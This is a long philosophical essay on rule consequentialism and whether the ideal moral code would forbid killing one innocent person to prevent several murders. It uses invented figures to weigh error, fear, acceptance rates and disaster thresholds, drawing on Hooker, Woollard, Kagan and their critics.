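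The burden of teaching a code can also change which code is best. In the encyclopedia's example, a demanding code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it. But instilling the demanding code would take away 7 units of good, while instilling the simple one would take away 1, so the simple code is better by 1 unit overall. Some rule consequentialists define the ideal code as the one that it would be best to *teach* to everyone, however many people end up accepting it. Such a code would be public. Murderers and blackmailers would be taught it too, and would know what decent people might do under pressure.

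### When the exception pays

To put the comparison into a formula, suppose that people who hold the qualified ban sometimes believe that killing one innocent person would stop *m* killings, and act on this belief. Let *q* be the probability that they are right. Let *c* be the further loss from having the clause in the code, in lives per occasion, including losses from reduced trust, false threats and teaching the clause.

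On each occasion, the killing saves *m* lives with probability *q*, and costs one life for certain. Compared with the strict ban, the expected gain from the clause is

*qm* − 1 − *c*.

The exception therefore does more good than harm when *qm* is greater than 1 + *c*, and breaks even when *q* equals (1 + *c*) ÷ *m*. The table shows how often people must be right for it to break even.

| Killings prevented (*m*) | No further cost (*c* = 0) | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
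|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 time in 2 | never pays | never pays |
| 5 | 1 time in 5 | 2 times in 5 | 4 times in 5 |
| 20 | 1 time in 20 | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 5 |
| 100 | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 50 | 1 time in 25 |

With five lives at stake and no other harm from the exception, it is worth having as long as people are right more than one time in five. Suppose someone is right half the time about whether the five murders will happen, and half the time about whether killing a sixth person would stop them. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, that person is right about both one time in four. Three in four of these killings would be pointless, but the exception would still save lives overall.

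People may do even worse than that. Hooker, in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, finds strong evidence of bias in most people's belief that the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country. A person permitted to kill may also stop looking for another way to prevent the murders, such as a warning, that would have saved all six people. If we count people as right only when nothing else would have worked, *q* falls further. But a defender of the strict ban who relies on error alone has to claim that people would be wrong more than four times in five, and that claim becomes harder to make as the number of lives at stake rises.

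The invented figures that favoured the ban earlier amounted to such a claim. People were right only 100 times in 600, so *q* was one in six, and the harm from fear was equivalent to 200 deaths, so *c* was one third. Had people been right 200 times in 600, the permission would have saved 1,000 lives and done harm equivalent to 800 deaths, and the ideal code would have included it.

The case for the strict ban must therefore rest mainly on *c*, which has to be fairly large. If *c* is 3, people must be right four times in five for the exception to break even. If *c* is 4 or more, the exception never does better than the ban with five lives at stake, however good people's judgement is.

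Fear is the obvious contributor, but its effect is not straightforward. Someone who knows only that they are one of the six people in the five-murders case has a five in six chance of dying under the strict ban, and a one in six chance if the agent kills. If they cared only about those odds, they would feel safer under the qualified ban. But under the strict ban, people know where danger comes from, since they don't have to fear anyone who accepts the ban. Under the qualified ban, any decent neighbour might kill them because of evidence they never see, and taking precautions against everyone is burdensome.

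The clause could also encourage false threats and invite serious ones. A gang that wants somebody dead could threaten to kill five others unless a conscientious stranger kills that person. If the gang makes the threat only because the clause exists, the strict ban would have saved the victim and endangered no one else. Suppose people always judge correctly whether a threat is serious. The clause then saves a net four lives in each case that would have arisen anyway and loses one in each case it invites. It does harm overall only if it invites more than four threats for every case that would have arisen anyway. That ratio is high but not absurd, because such cases are very rare without the clause and criminals learn quickly what works.

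Perhaps the best argument for the strict ban is that minimising cases are rare. Teaching the exception could weaken the reluctance to kill in everyone who learns it, but it saves lives only in the few cases where someone uses it. Suppose that ten real cases arise in a generation and that people handle every one correctly, saving 40 lives in all, but that learning the exception leads one person in ten million to commit an extra murder. In a generation of two billion people, that means 200 extra murders. Spread over the ten cases, *c* would be 20.

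But nobody has measured an effect of one in ten million, or is likely to. The argument would also count against other rarely used exceptions that Hooker wants to keep, including his prevent-disaster rule.

Perl, in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, raises a general worry about claims like these. He compares three rules about sacrificing a person's toe to save someone else's life. One requires the person's consent, one does not, and one requires only that the person would be expected to consent. Many of us have firm opinions about which rule is best, but a development economist who had studied how people behave under each rule would have no reason to consider those opinions. The same is true of opinions about *q* and *c*.

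Perl considers, and traces to John Stuart Mill, the answer that communities may have learned over many generations which rules work, even if no individual could prove it. If so, the wide and lasting hostility to killing innocent people would be some evidence against the exception. Perl doubts that this answer gives rule consequentialists what they need. In any case, it helps them less in ruling out the exception than in defending the ban in general. A community can learn from experience that murder is ruinous without ever having compared a ban that includes the exception with one that doesn't, since it has hardly ever faced a case in which the two differ.

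### How many people hold the code?

The size of *c* also depends on how many people accept the code, and philosophers disagree about what number to assume. Hooker assumes 90 per cent. Hooker and Fletcher (2008) defend this figure as a compromise in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*. They argue that it should be close to 100 per cent, because moral rules are meant for everyone, but low enough that the problems caused by people who reject the rules show up clearly. They concede that these considerations do not require exactly 90 per cent.

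They also specify that 90 per cent of *each* socio-economic group accepts the code. This addresses one of the difficulties Podgorski mentions. A rule telling the richest tenth of people to give away half their income would do a great deal of good if the poorest tenth rejected it, but almost none if the richest tenth did.

Michael Ridge objects that any single figure is arbitrary, since there is no reason to prefer it to 89 per cent, or 60. He would average each code's expected value over every level of acceptance from 0 to 100 per cent and choose the code with the highest average. Hooker and Fletcher reply that one extreme value can distort an average. In their example, one code is worth 100 units at each of three levels of acceptance. Another is worth 323 at full acceptance and −10 at the other two levels, so it wins with an average of 101. It would be odd to live by that code if full acceptance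 would never happen.

Smith suggests comparing codes, each at the level of acceptance where it does the most good. A generation choosing what to teach its children can also choose how much effort to put into teaching it, and may find that persuading the last few people takes more effort than it is worth. Tobia, in *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance*, objects that a code may do best at a level it is unlikely to reach. He would multiply a code's value at each level of acceptance by the probability of that level, and add up the results.

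In minimising cases, the choice among these proposals can determine whether the best code permits the killing. The exception can be used only when there are both murderers to stop and someone who accepts the code to stop them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the number of such occasions in a generation is 1,000 multiplied by the share of people who accept the code and by the share who do not. Each occasion puts five lives at stake and people judge correctly three times in five, so each killing saves two lives on average, after subtracting the victim. Teaching the clause and living among people who hold it does as much harm as losing 400 lives if everyone accepts the code, and proportionately less if fewer do.

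| Share who accept the code | Occasions | Lives saved, after subtracting victims | Further costs, in lives | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 240 | 480 | 240 | +240 |
| 80% | 160 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 90% | 90 | 180 | 360 | −180 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

At Hooker's 90 per cent acceptance, the exception does harm, so the ideal code contains the strict ban. Ridge's average over every whole percentage from 0 to 100 is a gain of 130 lives, so his theory would permit the killing. Under Smith's method, the result depends on how well the rest of the code works. If each version of the code does most good when more than 80 per cent of people hold it, the ideal code contains the strict ban. If the version with the strict ban does most good at some lower level of acceptance, adding the exception would improve it. Tobia's method favours the strict ban if acceptance is almost sure to lie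 somewhere between, say, 85 and 95 per cent.

These results suggest that the strict ban suits a fairly decent society, in which the exception would have few uses and many people would have to learn it. Miller (2016) proposes calculating how widely people would accept a code instead of stipulating one rate for everything in it. This seems to help the case for the strict ban, because far more than 90 per cent of people can learn not to murder, even if fewer learn to be generous. At 99 per cent acceptance, the clause in the example would save about 20 lives but lead to almost 400 deaths.

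In *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions*, however, Tobia argues that Miller's proposal only moves the difficulty. The same teaching method may produce different levels of acceptance, and teachers may not carry it out as planned, so we would still have to decide whether to judge a code by its best result, its average result or something else.

Smith also objects that we can't know what happens when 90 per cent of people accept a code unless we know what the other 10 per cent do. In one of her examples, half the people accept a code. If the rest act from self-interest, one code is better than another by 175 units to 160. If the rest follow the prevailing morality, the other code is better by 80 to 70. In the example of the two bans, everyone who rejects the code counts as a potential murderer. If most of them are only cheats and thieves, the exception will be used far less often and its drawbacks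 will be greater per use.

Smith thinks this problem, together with the one about conditional rules, is fatal to every likely version of the theory. Yeo (2017), in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, disputes both objections. Tobia's approach suggests that a natural response to the problem about people who reject the code is to estimate how likely they are to behave in various ways. That would give the code an expected value, but nobody should trust it to be accurate to within a few lives.

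Hooker and Fletcher think that the level of acceptance matters less for the ban on killing than for some other rules. People may be excused from certain burdens when others refuse to share them, but it seems wrong to kill an innocent person however badly everyone else behaves. This is surely correct as a report of what most people believe, but it does not show that the ideal code would include a ban that strict. In reply to Ridge, Hooker and Fletcher *suppose* that the code includes such a ban at 90 per cent acceptance, and the exception clause is a challenge to that supposition.

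The code takes only limited account of other people's failings. To discourage free riding, it need not require kindness or self-denying restraint towards those who refuse to show the same to others. This might release an agent from some duties towards the five murderers, but it does not permit killing the sixth person, who has not refused anyone kindness or restraint.

### Codes for other worlds

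Podgorski believes that people who dispute the acceptance rate miss a deeper problem. An agent might face the five murders in a society where only 60 per cent of people hold the code. In the invented example, the exception would save 240 lives in such a society. Under Hooker's theory, the agent must still refuse because the exception would cost lives in a society with 90 per cent acceptance, even though refusing will not bring that society about.

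To isolate the problem, Podgorski invents devices that respond to patterns of behaviour. One will produce endless benefits if everyone accepts a rule requiring a jumping jack at noon. Another will destroy the universe if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while some people reject the rule, as some in fact do. On a theory that ranks rules by the results of universal acceptance, the jumping-jack rule still comes out highest, so people should follow it even though this destroys the universe. The same problem arises for Hooker if we change "everyone" to "90 per cent". Adding a rule against causing disasters does not help, since we can suppose that the benefits come only if people accept the jumping-jack rule without exceptions.

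Podgorski concludes that what an agent ought to do should not depend on the value of worlds the agent cannot bring about. He applies this to a case much like the five murders, in which shooting one person would prevent someone else from killing twenty. Woodard has suggested that a pattern of action can give people reasons even when nobody else is cooperating and the pattern has no chance of coming about. Podgorski thinks it more natural to explain the wrongness of the shooting by an agent-relative constraint, or by something objectionable in a pattern that the shooting would actually help create.

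Perl accepts part of this criticism. He agrees that a device that never goes off should not change anyone's duties, and recommends that rule consequentialists look at actual patterns of behaviour. His example, borrowed from Judith Jarvis Thomson, is a sheriff who can stop a mob from hanging five people only by framing one innocent person for murder. One sheriff can't destroy trust in the courts with an undiscovered frame-up, or create that trust by being honest. But a trusted justice system is a great good, and it exists because officials in general do not frame people. On Perl's account, the value of that pattern helps make the frame-up wrong.

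This avoids appealing to an imaginary society where 90 per cent of people accept the code, but it implies that breaking a promise would not be wrong in a world of constant war where nobody kept promises, because there would be no valuable practice to make it wrong. The ban on killing might lapse there for the same reason. Perl replies that our firm convictions about such worlds are projections from our own world, and so are not evidence against the theory.

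A more immediate difficulty is that both bans fit a practice in which almost nobody kills innocent people, since they differ only when a killing would prevent more killings. The practice shows that a ban on killing is valuable, but not which ban people are following. The sheriff's case is easier because courts have a settled practice of not punishing people they know to be innocent, and their usefulness depends on it, whereas a stranger on a footbridge holds no office that depends on such a practice.

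### Does the reply to the collapse objection cover one exception?

The choice between the two bans raises a narrow version of an older objection to rule consequentialism, the collapse objection. According to this objection, the best rules would gain exceptions until they required exactly what act consequentialism requires. If a rule against stealing has bad results in some situation, a rule with an exception for that situation seems better. The same reasoning applies to every other situation where the rule has bad results.

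Podgorski shows that the objection succeeds against compliance-based versions of the theory that count the results of this agent's compliance in the agent's actual circumstances. We can amend the strict ban by adding an exception for precisely those circumstances, down to the date and the colour of the footbridge. If everyone's behaviour is otherwise unchanged, four more people live. The amended rule therefore beats the strict ban, and similar amendments will beat any rule that ever forbids the best act. A version that ignores what happens in the agent's actual circumstances escapes this argument but faces the problem of the jumping jacks.

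Hooker's reply depends on judging codes by the effects of internalising them. Nobody could teach children an endless list of exceptions. If people knew that others were always ready to make exceptions, they could not rely on one another. The encyclopedia entry adds that a rule full of exceptions gives people too many chances to persuade themselves that one covers what they already wanted to do. A code that people can learn and trust will therefore sometimes forbid the act with the best results.

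This is a good reply to the charge that the whole theory collapses, but a much weaker reason to exclude one simple exception. "Except to prevent more killings" adds five words to the rule, and a child who can learn that killing in self-defence is different from murder can learn this exception too. People would also be less tempted to abuse it than an exception to the rule against theft. A thief gains from believing that an exception applies, whereas most people who had to kill a stranger to stop five murders would be desperate to believe that it did not. Finally, one clear exception need not damage trust as much as a general readiness to make exceptions.

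A code with this clause would still be very different from act consequentialism. It would forbid the surgeon to kill the healthy patient, because deaths from disease are not killings. It could also forbid lies, thefts and broken promises that did slightly more good than harm. So Hooker can be right that rule consequentialism does not collapse into act consequentialism, even if the ideal code permits the killing in the five-murders case. The clause changes little in the code, but it removes the constraint that needed explaining, because a ban on killing that gives way whenever one killing would prevent several is not a constraint.

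The reply is stronger if we consider how few exceptions people can learn. The best code will include those that do the most good for the effort they require. Self-defence is common enough to include, but most people will never encounter a minimising case. If covering such cases required a special clause, leaving it out might well be sensible. The argument is weaker if a more general rule, which the code needs anyway, would cover them without extra teaching.

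The best rule may also turn out to be neither of the two bans. Kagan argues in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) that no coherent constraint against harming can be defended. A rule consequentialist who hopes to defend one has to show that the best rules take that form. Perl, drawing on Kagan's *Normative Ethics* (1998), notes that rules have consequences only when people adopt them in some particular way, for instance when everyone complies with them or most people accept them. Once we had specified how a rule is adopted, it would be surprising if the one with the best effects always matched a familiar moral conviction.

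The formula gives a reason for this doubt, because it makes the strictness of the ban depend on how often people are mistaken and how easily others can exploit them, and these factors do not match the distinctions that ordinary morality draws. A gang that demands a killing can repeat its demand if the tactic works, so the best code would, all else being equal, be stricter about yielding to the gang than about pushing a stranger in front of a trolley to save five people, which does not encourage further threats. Yet many people who believe in constraints think that pushing the stranger is plainly wrong, and do not base this on any guess about future threats.

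A rule consequentialist can answer that separate rules for gangs and trolleys would be harder to teach, and that one plain ban might do better than either a finer rule or a broad permission. This is quite plausible when the numbers are small. If each use of an exception does further harm equal to one death, killing one person to prevent two killings never produces a net saving of lives, even if people always judge correctly. With five killings to prevent, the same further harm makes the strict ban better only if people are wrong more than three times in five. With a hundred, even if people are right only half the time, a defender of the ban would have to believe that each use of the exception did further harm equal to at least 49 deaths.

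## Does the rule to prevent disasters let the killing back in?

Hooker's code includes a prevent-disaster rule, which requires people to break other rules when necessary to prevent a disaster. This rule might cover the five-murders case even if a specific exception for killings that prevent more killings would be too rarely useful to be worth teaching. If five murders count as a disaster under the rule, the agent must kill the sixth person.

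Hooker includes the rule to answer the objection that rule consequentialism would require following its rules even when this led to catastrophe. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he gives the example of a nuclear power plant that you can reach in time to switch off only by taking someone's car without permission. A code that lets you take the car has better expected consequences than one that doesn't.

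In *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, Card (2007) complains that Hooker does not explain precisely how this exception fits the rest of his theory. The basic explanation seems simple. A disaster is a great loss of value, so a code that lets people avert disasters will have better consequences than an otherwise identical code that does not, unless the permission itself does too much harm. Permission to kill could do a great deal of harm, unlike permission to take cars in a nuclear emergency, which does very little.

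Hooker distinguishes an overriding commitment to prevent disasters from an overriding commitment to maximise the good, so the rule does not let people break other rules whenever doing so would produce better results. Someone who could do slightly more good by lying than by telling the truth would normally have no disaster to prevent, and so should tell the truth.

### How large a disaster justifies a killing?

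Five murders in one day are a disaster in the ordinary sense, but what Hooker counts as a disaster depends on the rule being broken. In a passage that Woodard quotes, Hooker writes that a small disaster can justify breaking a small promise, that stealing requires a larger one, and that seriously injuring innocent people requires "a much larger disaster".

Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, shows why a single standard for what counts as a disaster would not work. If one death never counted, breaking a promise to save a life would be wrong, but if one death always counted, cutting off one person's legs to save another's life would be permissible. Woollard therefore proposes that an outcome is a disaster relative to a particular prohibition and context if the ideal code would permit breaking that prohibition in that context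 to avoid the outcome.

Two murders are almost certainly not a large enough disaster to justify breaking the ban on killing. If Hooker's scale of disasters allows even a serious injury only to prevent a much larger disaster, it must require a still larger one for a killing. Two deaths are only twice the harm of the killing itself. Hooker also argues that if two outcomes differ only slightly in value, either both are disasters or neither is. If that applies to one murder and two, killing one person to prevent two murders either replaces one disaster with another or prevents no disaster. This argument is weaker, because a whole life is hardly a slight difference, and any boundary between disasters and lesser harms will separate some outcomes that are almost equally bad. Hooker's 2020 chapter allows for exceptional cases of that kind.

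It is harder to say whether five murders count as a disaster, because Hooker gives no figures. Woollard's example of the legs suggests that five is too few. Death is much worse than losing one's legs, yet saving one person's life does not justify cutting off another's legs. A harm can therefore be considerably greater than the harm needed to prevent it and still not be great enough to justify that harm.

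The case of the surgeon who could kill one healthy patient to save five others is a stronger argument. The prevent-disaster rule is about harm, and people lose their lives whether they die of disease or are murdered. If preventing five deaths could justify a killing, it is hard to see why the surgeon should not operate. Minimising cases are rare, but hospitals always have patients who need organs, so everyone would have reason to fear going to one. The narrower exception, which allowed killing only to prevent other killings, did not have this drawback.

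Lawlor (2004), in *Hooker's Ideal Code and the Sacrifice Problem*, doubts that such considerations settle the matter. He imagines a lottery that takes vital organs from healthy people who have already lived fairly long and full lives, and gives them to people who would otherwise die young. Hooker's priority for the worst off seems to favour the young patients. The unease of healthy people and the difficulty of getting anyone to internalise such a rule count against the lottery, but Lawlor thinks it unclear whether they outweigh that priority. The unease might be smaller if the donors came from a small group and everyone else knew they were not in it. This is a real difficulty for Hooker, but a surgeon who decides privately whom to kill would frighten people far more than a public lottery with published terms. So even if Lawlor is right about the lottery, the code could still set the threshold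 for private killing above five.

The answer is unclear when a hundred murders are at stake. A hundred lives are a lot to lose for the sake of a rule, but a general permission to kill one person to save a hundred would apply well beyond minimising cases. The review of Hooker's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the world is full of disasters that personal sacrifice could relieve, and gives the example of Molly, who could save hundreds of children from blindness by giving Oxfam her entire fortune. Suppose instead that the money would save a hundred lives, and that Molly has left it to Oxfam in her will but intends to live for another forty years. Few people would want a code that permitted someone to kill her so that Oxfam got the money sooner.

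The code might distinguish a hundred imminent murders from a hundred deaths from continuing poverty. Woollard draws a similar distinction within duties to help, between a duty to contribute regularly towards continuing need and a duty to make large sacrifices when one is personally involved in a crisis. People find this distinction natural, so it should not be too hard to teach. If the code extended it to killing, it might permit killing to prevent a hundred murders but not to prevent a hundred deaths from poverty.

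A million murders would be enough to trigger any plausible version of the rule. Hooker states the rule as a requirement, so the agent would normally have a duty to kill the one person, not just permission.

### What changes at the threshold

The result is a threshold constraint in Rawling's sense. It forbids the killing when two lives are at stake, and probably when five are, but stops forbidding it at some number below a million. It still satisfies Scheffler's definition of a constraint.

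On Woodard's reading of the prevent-disaster rule, the threshold is simply the point at which the standing reason to prevent harm becomes overriding.

We can put a simple version of this into figures. Suppose that the reason not to kill one innocent person is as strong as the reason to save *w* people, and that reasons of each kind add up. Killing *k* people to save *n* is then permissible only if

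*n* > *wk*.

If *w* is, say, 50, the agent may not kill one person to save five but may kill one to save a hundred.

The formula also shows why the threshold should not be a fixed number of deaths. Suppose an agent could save a million people only by killing 200,000. The agent would save only five people for each person killed, as in the five-murders case, yet a crude reading of the rule would permit the killings because they are necessary to prevent a disaster. With *w* at 50, killing 200,000 people would be justified only if it saved more than ten million.

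The ban on killing also does not lapse completely once the stakes are high enough. Suppose that killing one person would save a million, and killing a second would save three more. The first killing is permissible, but the second is not, because the million are already safe and three lives are too few to justify another killing. A theory that switched to act consequentialism in every emergency would require both killings.

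Woodard does not propose this formula, and a real code would hardly be so tidy. People would not have to learn the formula anyway. Woodard quotes another passage in which Hooker describes people who are averse both to breaking promises and to letting others suffer losses. They would break a small promise to prevent a huge loss, but would not break a solemn promise to prevent a small loss.

This also removes an apparent circularity in Woollard's definition of disaster. Telling people to break rules to prevent disasters would be useless if they knew only that a disaster is whatever justifies breaking rules. But people who have acquired aversions of the right strength don't need a definition to decide when to break a rule.

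### Must the code name a number?

Woollard discusses an example of Kahn's in which a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie. Kahn thinks that if we remove the Londoners from the example one at a time, we eventually reach a number too small to count as a disaster.

Woollard replies that preventing a year's torture of even one Londoner would justify a lie, but agrees that the puzzle returns if John must cut off Harriet's finger instead of lying. Richard Arneson had already asked the question that makes such cases awkward in *Sophisticated rule consequentialism* (2005). If it is irrational and wrong to follow the code when the result is a disaster, why is it not also irrational and wrong when the result is a near disaster?

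Kahn (2013), in *Rule consequentialism and disasters*, answers that the theory has a principled way to distinguish disasters from other outcomes. According to Woollard, Kahn counts an outcome as a disaster if letting everyone break a rule when there is no other way to prevent that outcome would have greater net value than not letting them. If we could calculate both values, we could presumably find the exact number of victims at which an outcome becomes a disaster.

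Woollard objects that this leaves out the difficulty of internalising the code. People would struggle to learn a different number for every rule, sacrifice and context. They would also have to see a great moral difference between torturing *n* people and torturing *n* − 1, and would reasonably want to know why the line fell at *n*. Woollard compares this to a code that treated pain as more or less important because it occurred on a Tuesday, which would be very hard to internalise without an explanation of what was special about Tuesdays.

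Precise limits are sometimes worth the trouble. A motorway speed limit of 70 miles an hour helps drivers avoid dangerous speeds and makes penalties fairer. But few people will ever have to decide how many people must be saved from torture to justify cutting off someone's finger, so an exact figure would do little good. In cases of blackmail it could do harm, because a gang would know how many hostages to take.

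Woollard concludes that in some cases breaking the rule is neither definitely permissible nor definitely wrong. Hooker's code can accommodate these cases because it includes dispositions to blame people and to feel guilt, as well as verdicts about acts. If killing one person to prevent a hundred murders is such a case, it might be appropriate to expect the agent to feel regret but not to blame them. Like Hooker, Woollard considers this imprecision a virtue, because ordinary moral thinking is equally imprecise about how bad the results must be to justify breaking the rule.

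This is a convincing argument against teaching people a number, but a less convincing argument that no exact threshold exists, since a balance of reasons could tip at an exact point without anyone having to treat that point as special. Woodard's reading allows for an exact threshold or none. It also suggests an answer to Arneson, which is that a near disaster gives people almost as much reason to break the rule as a disaster does, but not quite enough to outweigh the reason for keeping it.

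Kahn and Woollard agree that vagueness would not put rule consequentialism at a disadvantage, because other plausible theories also need something like a disaster clause. That defence works for a hundred murders, about which many people are unsure, but it would not work for five. If five murders fell within the vague range, rule consequentialism would not definitely forbid the killing, and so would fail to explain the constraint in its central case. Hooker therefore needs the arguments from the legs and the surgeon, because the word "disaster" does not by itself establish that five murders are too few to count as one.

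### An explanation or a concession?

Woodard thinks the prevent-disaster rule is an impressive feature of Hooker's theory, because other theories with non-absolute constraints do not similarly explain why preventing harm sometimes takes precedence. The explanation is that the benefits of an exception grow with the number of lives it saves, while many of its drawbacks do not. The comparison of codes that supports the ban on killing therefore also limits it, and it permits breaking a promise to prevent much smaller harms than would justify killing.

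Many deontologists accept such a limit because the alternative seems monstrous, but they don't derive it from whatever supports the constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* recounts the political theorist Michael Walzer's argument that a "supreme emergency" justified the Allied terror bombing of German cities early in the Second World War. Someone who agrees still needs to explain why an emergency of that size overrode the civilians' rights when a smaller one would not have.

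An absolute ban would need no threshold, but it causes problems when people are unsure whether an act will kill. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others risk being irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. For example, an absolute ban on killing would forbid driving to work if it covered every act with any chance of killing an innocent person, and would hardly ever apply if it covered only acts that were certain to kill.

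A critic may answer that a threshold seems to concede what the constraint was supposed to deny, that lives can be added up. If the agent may kill one person because a million lives outweigh one, then the agent who refuses to kill one to save five seems to have done the same calculation and reached a different answer. Lawlor raises a related worry about organs, suggesting that even if a calculation protected healthy people, we should not need it to know that redistributing their organs by force is wrong. Hooker concedes that many people will find the idea of such a calculation counterintuitive.

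The critic is right that Hooker's theory permits the killing when the stakes are high enough. Anyone who thinks that no number of lives could justify it should reject the theory. But they must also reject every other threshold view, including those that many deontologists hold.

The prevent-disaster rule also differs from the paradox in that the reason for killing is to prevent great harm, not to reduce the number of violations. The rule would permit killing one person to stop a plague that would otherwise kill a million, even though this would increase the number of killings from none to one. So an agent who kills under this rule to prevent a million murders need not be trying to minimise murder.

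However, the threshold, like the ban itself, depends on people's fear and error. If later generations judged emergencies much better and trusted one another more, the best code for them might set a lower threshold, perhaps even five, although the victim's claim not to be killed would seem no weaker.

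## Is it coherent to choose rules for their results and then refuse the better result?

Suppose that the ideal code forbids killing one innocent person to prevent five murders. Much of what makes the code good is that people who hold it kill less and trust one another more. But in this case the agent knows that obeying the code will mean five killings and breaking it will mean one. The paradox of deontology returns here as a puzzle about following rules. If the code is good partly because it leads to fewer killings, why should the agent obey it when disobeying it would lead to fewer?

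George Berkeley, arguably the first rule consequentialist, wrote in 1712 that we frame moral rules for the good of mankind, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Critics ask why people who frame a rule for the good of mankind should keep to it when breaking it would do mankind more good.

### Rule worship

The act utilitarian J. J. C. Smart called this rule worship. In one of his examples, which Rajczi recounts in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, you promise a friend dying on a desert island that his fortune will go to a jockey club. After your rescue, you realise that a hospital could do more good with the money. Smart could see why the good an act will do is a reason for doing it, but not why belonging to a class of acts that usually do good should be one. He thought one might as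 well pick a man to play for Australia because all his brothers have played.

The general usefulness of a rule is evidence that following it will be useful this time, but the agent in the five-murders case already knows that it won't be. The agent is like a selector who has watched the man fail all season and no longer needs his brothers' success as evidence of whether he can play.

Rule consequentialists often answer this charge with the prevent-disaster rule, but that rule does not cover the gift to a jockey club, because the gift is not a disaster. The rule also does not help with the five murders if five deaths are too few to trigger it. A constraint applies only where the prevent-disaster rule does not override it, and in those cases the agent still accepts a worse result for the sake of a rule.

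The incoherence objection also claims that refusing the better result conflicts with the theory's own standard. Wiland (2010), in *The Incoherence Objection in Moral Theory*, treats Smart's complaint as one instance of a more general objection to moral theories. Many rule consequentialists say that well-being is the only thing good in itself, and choose rules on that basis. It then seems arbitrary for them not to judge acts by how much well-being they produce. This objection is the counterpart of the collapse objection, because a code whose requirements differ from those of act consequentialism must sometimes forbid the act with the best results.

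Card directs the objection at Hooker, using the case of a judge who could prevent a riot by convicting an innocent person. The riot would be very bad but not a disaster, so Hooker's code forbids the conviction. An act consequentialist can accept that a judge with the best possible character might be unable to convict, and still say that the judge acts wrongly by refusing. Hooker has to say that the judge acts rightly, but this verdict does not produce more good just because it fits our intuitions. Card argues that the theory is therefore either inconsistent or "desperately unmotivated as a form of consequentialism", because it must give ultimate value to something other than good consequences.

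Card finds a hint of this other value in Hooker's preference for familiar moral convictions when codes tie. The evidence is weak, because Hooker gives a good consequentialist reason for that preference, the risk of unforeseen bad effects. But Card is right that the results of the judge's refusal don't count in its favour, so something else has to.

### Why judge only rules by their results?

Kagan's *Evaluative Focal Points* (2000) raises the problem in a more general form. An evaluative focal point is a kind of thing that a moral theory assesses, such as acts, rules, motives or institutions. Rule consequentialism assesses rules directly, by their consequences, but acts only indirectly, by whether the rules allow them. Kagan asks why, if we may judge rules directly, we may not judge acts directly too.

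Kagan describes a theory, which other philosophers call global consequentialism, that judges everything directly by whether its own consequences are as good as those of the alternatives. In the five-murders case, it might well imply that the ban is the best rule for the agent to hold and that killing the sixth person is the best act. Whether to blame the agent would depend separately on whether blame would do any good. The theory includes no constraint, because the merits of the rule do not affect whether the act is right.

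Kagan also criticises a theory that assesses acts directly and rules only by the acts they lead to. On such a theory, simply counting right acts would be a mistake, as an example from Hooker shows. One way of making decisions leads to the best available act 990 times and to disaster 10 times, while another leads to 1,000 acts that are each slightly worse than the best. The second may do more good, even though act consequentialism counts none of its acts as right. We therefore have to weigh acts by the good they do, and Kagan thinks that this amounts to giving up the theory. Chappell (2009), in *What Global Consequentialism Isn't*, calls this argument an important error. The argument does seem to leave something out, because rules can do good without affecting what anyone does. Kagan himself notes that merely thinking about a set of rules may reassure people.

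Accepting a rule can do good that acting on it does not, which causes trouble for rule consequentialism. Chappell (2022), in *Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, imagines a demon who will torture everyone unless we come to accept and approve of torturing puppies. Our approval would satisfy the demon, so actually torturing a puppy would achieve nothing. The best code to accept therefore approves of torturing puppies, but nobody has any reason to do it. Chappell concludes that a reason to accept a rule need not be a reason to act on it, although rule consequentialism depends on a link between the two.

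This matters for the ban on killing because part of the case for a strict ban was that people feel safer among others who hold it. Chappell considers a revised theory that counts only the value of the acts a rule leads to. This theory would deal with the demon case, but Chappell finds it ad hoc, and reassurance would no longer count in favor of the strict ban. In the invented figures used earlier, people acted 600 times on a permission to kill, and their fear of one another did as much harm as 200 deaths. If they had been right 150 times, they would have saved 750 people and killed 600, a net gain of 150 lives, so only the fear would have justified the ban.

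Hooker objects that global consequentialism's verdicts fit together badly. Suppose the agent holds the ban because it is the best rule to hold, and therefore refuses to kill the sixth person. According to global consequentialism, she decided in the right way but did the wrong thing, and killing would have been right. On this view, whether or not she kills, we should blame her if doing so would be useful. Hooker grants that these verdicts are consistent but finds them "extremely counterintuitive", because only wrong acts are blameworthy and a wrong act is blameworthy unless the agent has an excuse. The conflict disappears if the rules that should guide decisions also determine which acts are wrong.

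This gives Kagan a reason to treat acts differently from rules, namely that we need judgements about acts to guide decisions and blame. Global consequentialists can reply that these are different questions and that it isn't odd for them to have different answers. Hooker removes the conflict between deciding well and acting rightly, but he has to accept a conflict between acting rightly and producing the most good.

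### No overriding aim of maximising the good

Hooker has defended the theory's consistency several times, including in *Rule-consequentialism and Internal Consistency* (2007), a reply to Card. He mainly argues that the objection presupposes an overriding commitment to maximise the good. Anyone with that commitment would be incoherent if they forbade the act with the best results. Hooker denies that rule consequentialists need this commitment, and he first considers whether it is part of the psychology of people who accept the theory.

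Rule consequentialists' most basic moral motive could be to do what is impartially defensible, which roughly means what they could defend without giving special standing to any person, group or country. They could also believe that acting on impartially justified rules is impartially defensible, and that rule consequentialism is the best account of which rules those are. People with this motive and these beliefs would follow the ideal code without aiming to maximise the good.

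Rule consequentialism is not committed to the claim that each act should produce as much good as possible. That claim does not follow from selecting rules solely for their consequences, or from judging acts by those rules.

Hooker distinguishes the principle that rule consequentialists accept from their reasons for accepting it. His own argument uses the method of reflective equilibrium. He thinks that rule consequentialism fits our moral convictions better than any other theory that rests on a single impartial principle. This argument has no consequentialist premise, which Hooker considers a strength because such a premise would beg the question against non-consequentialists.

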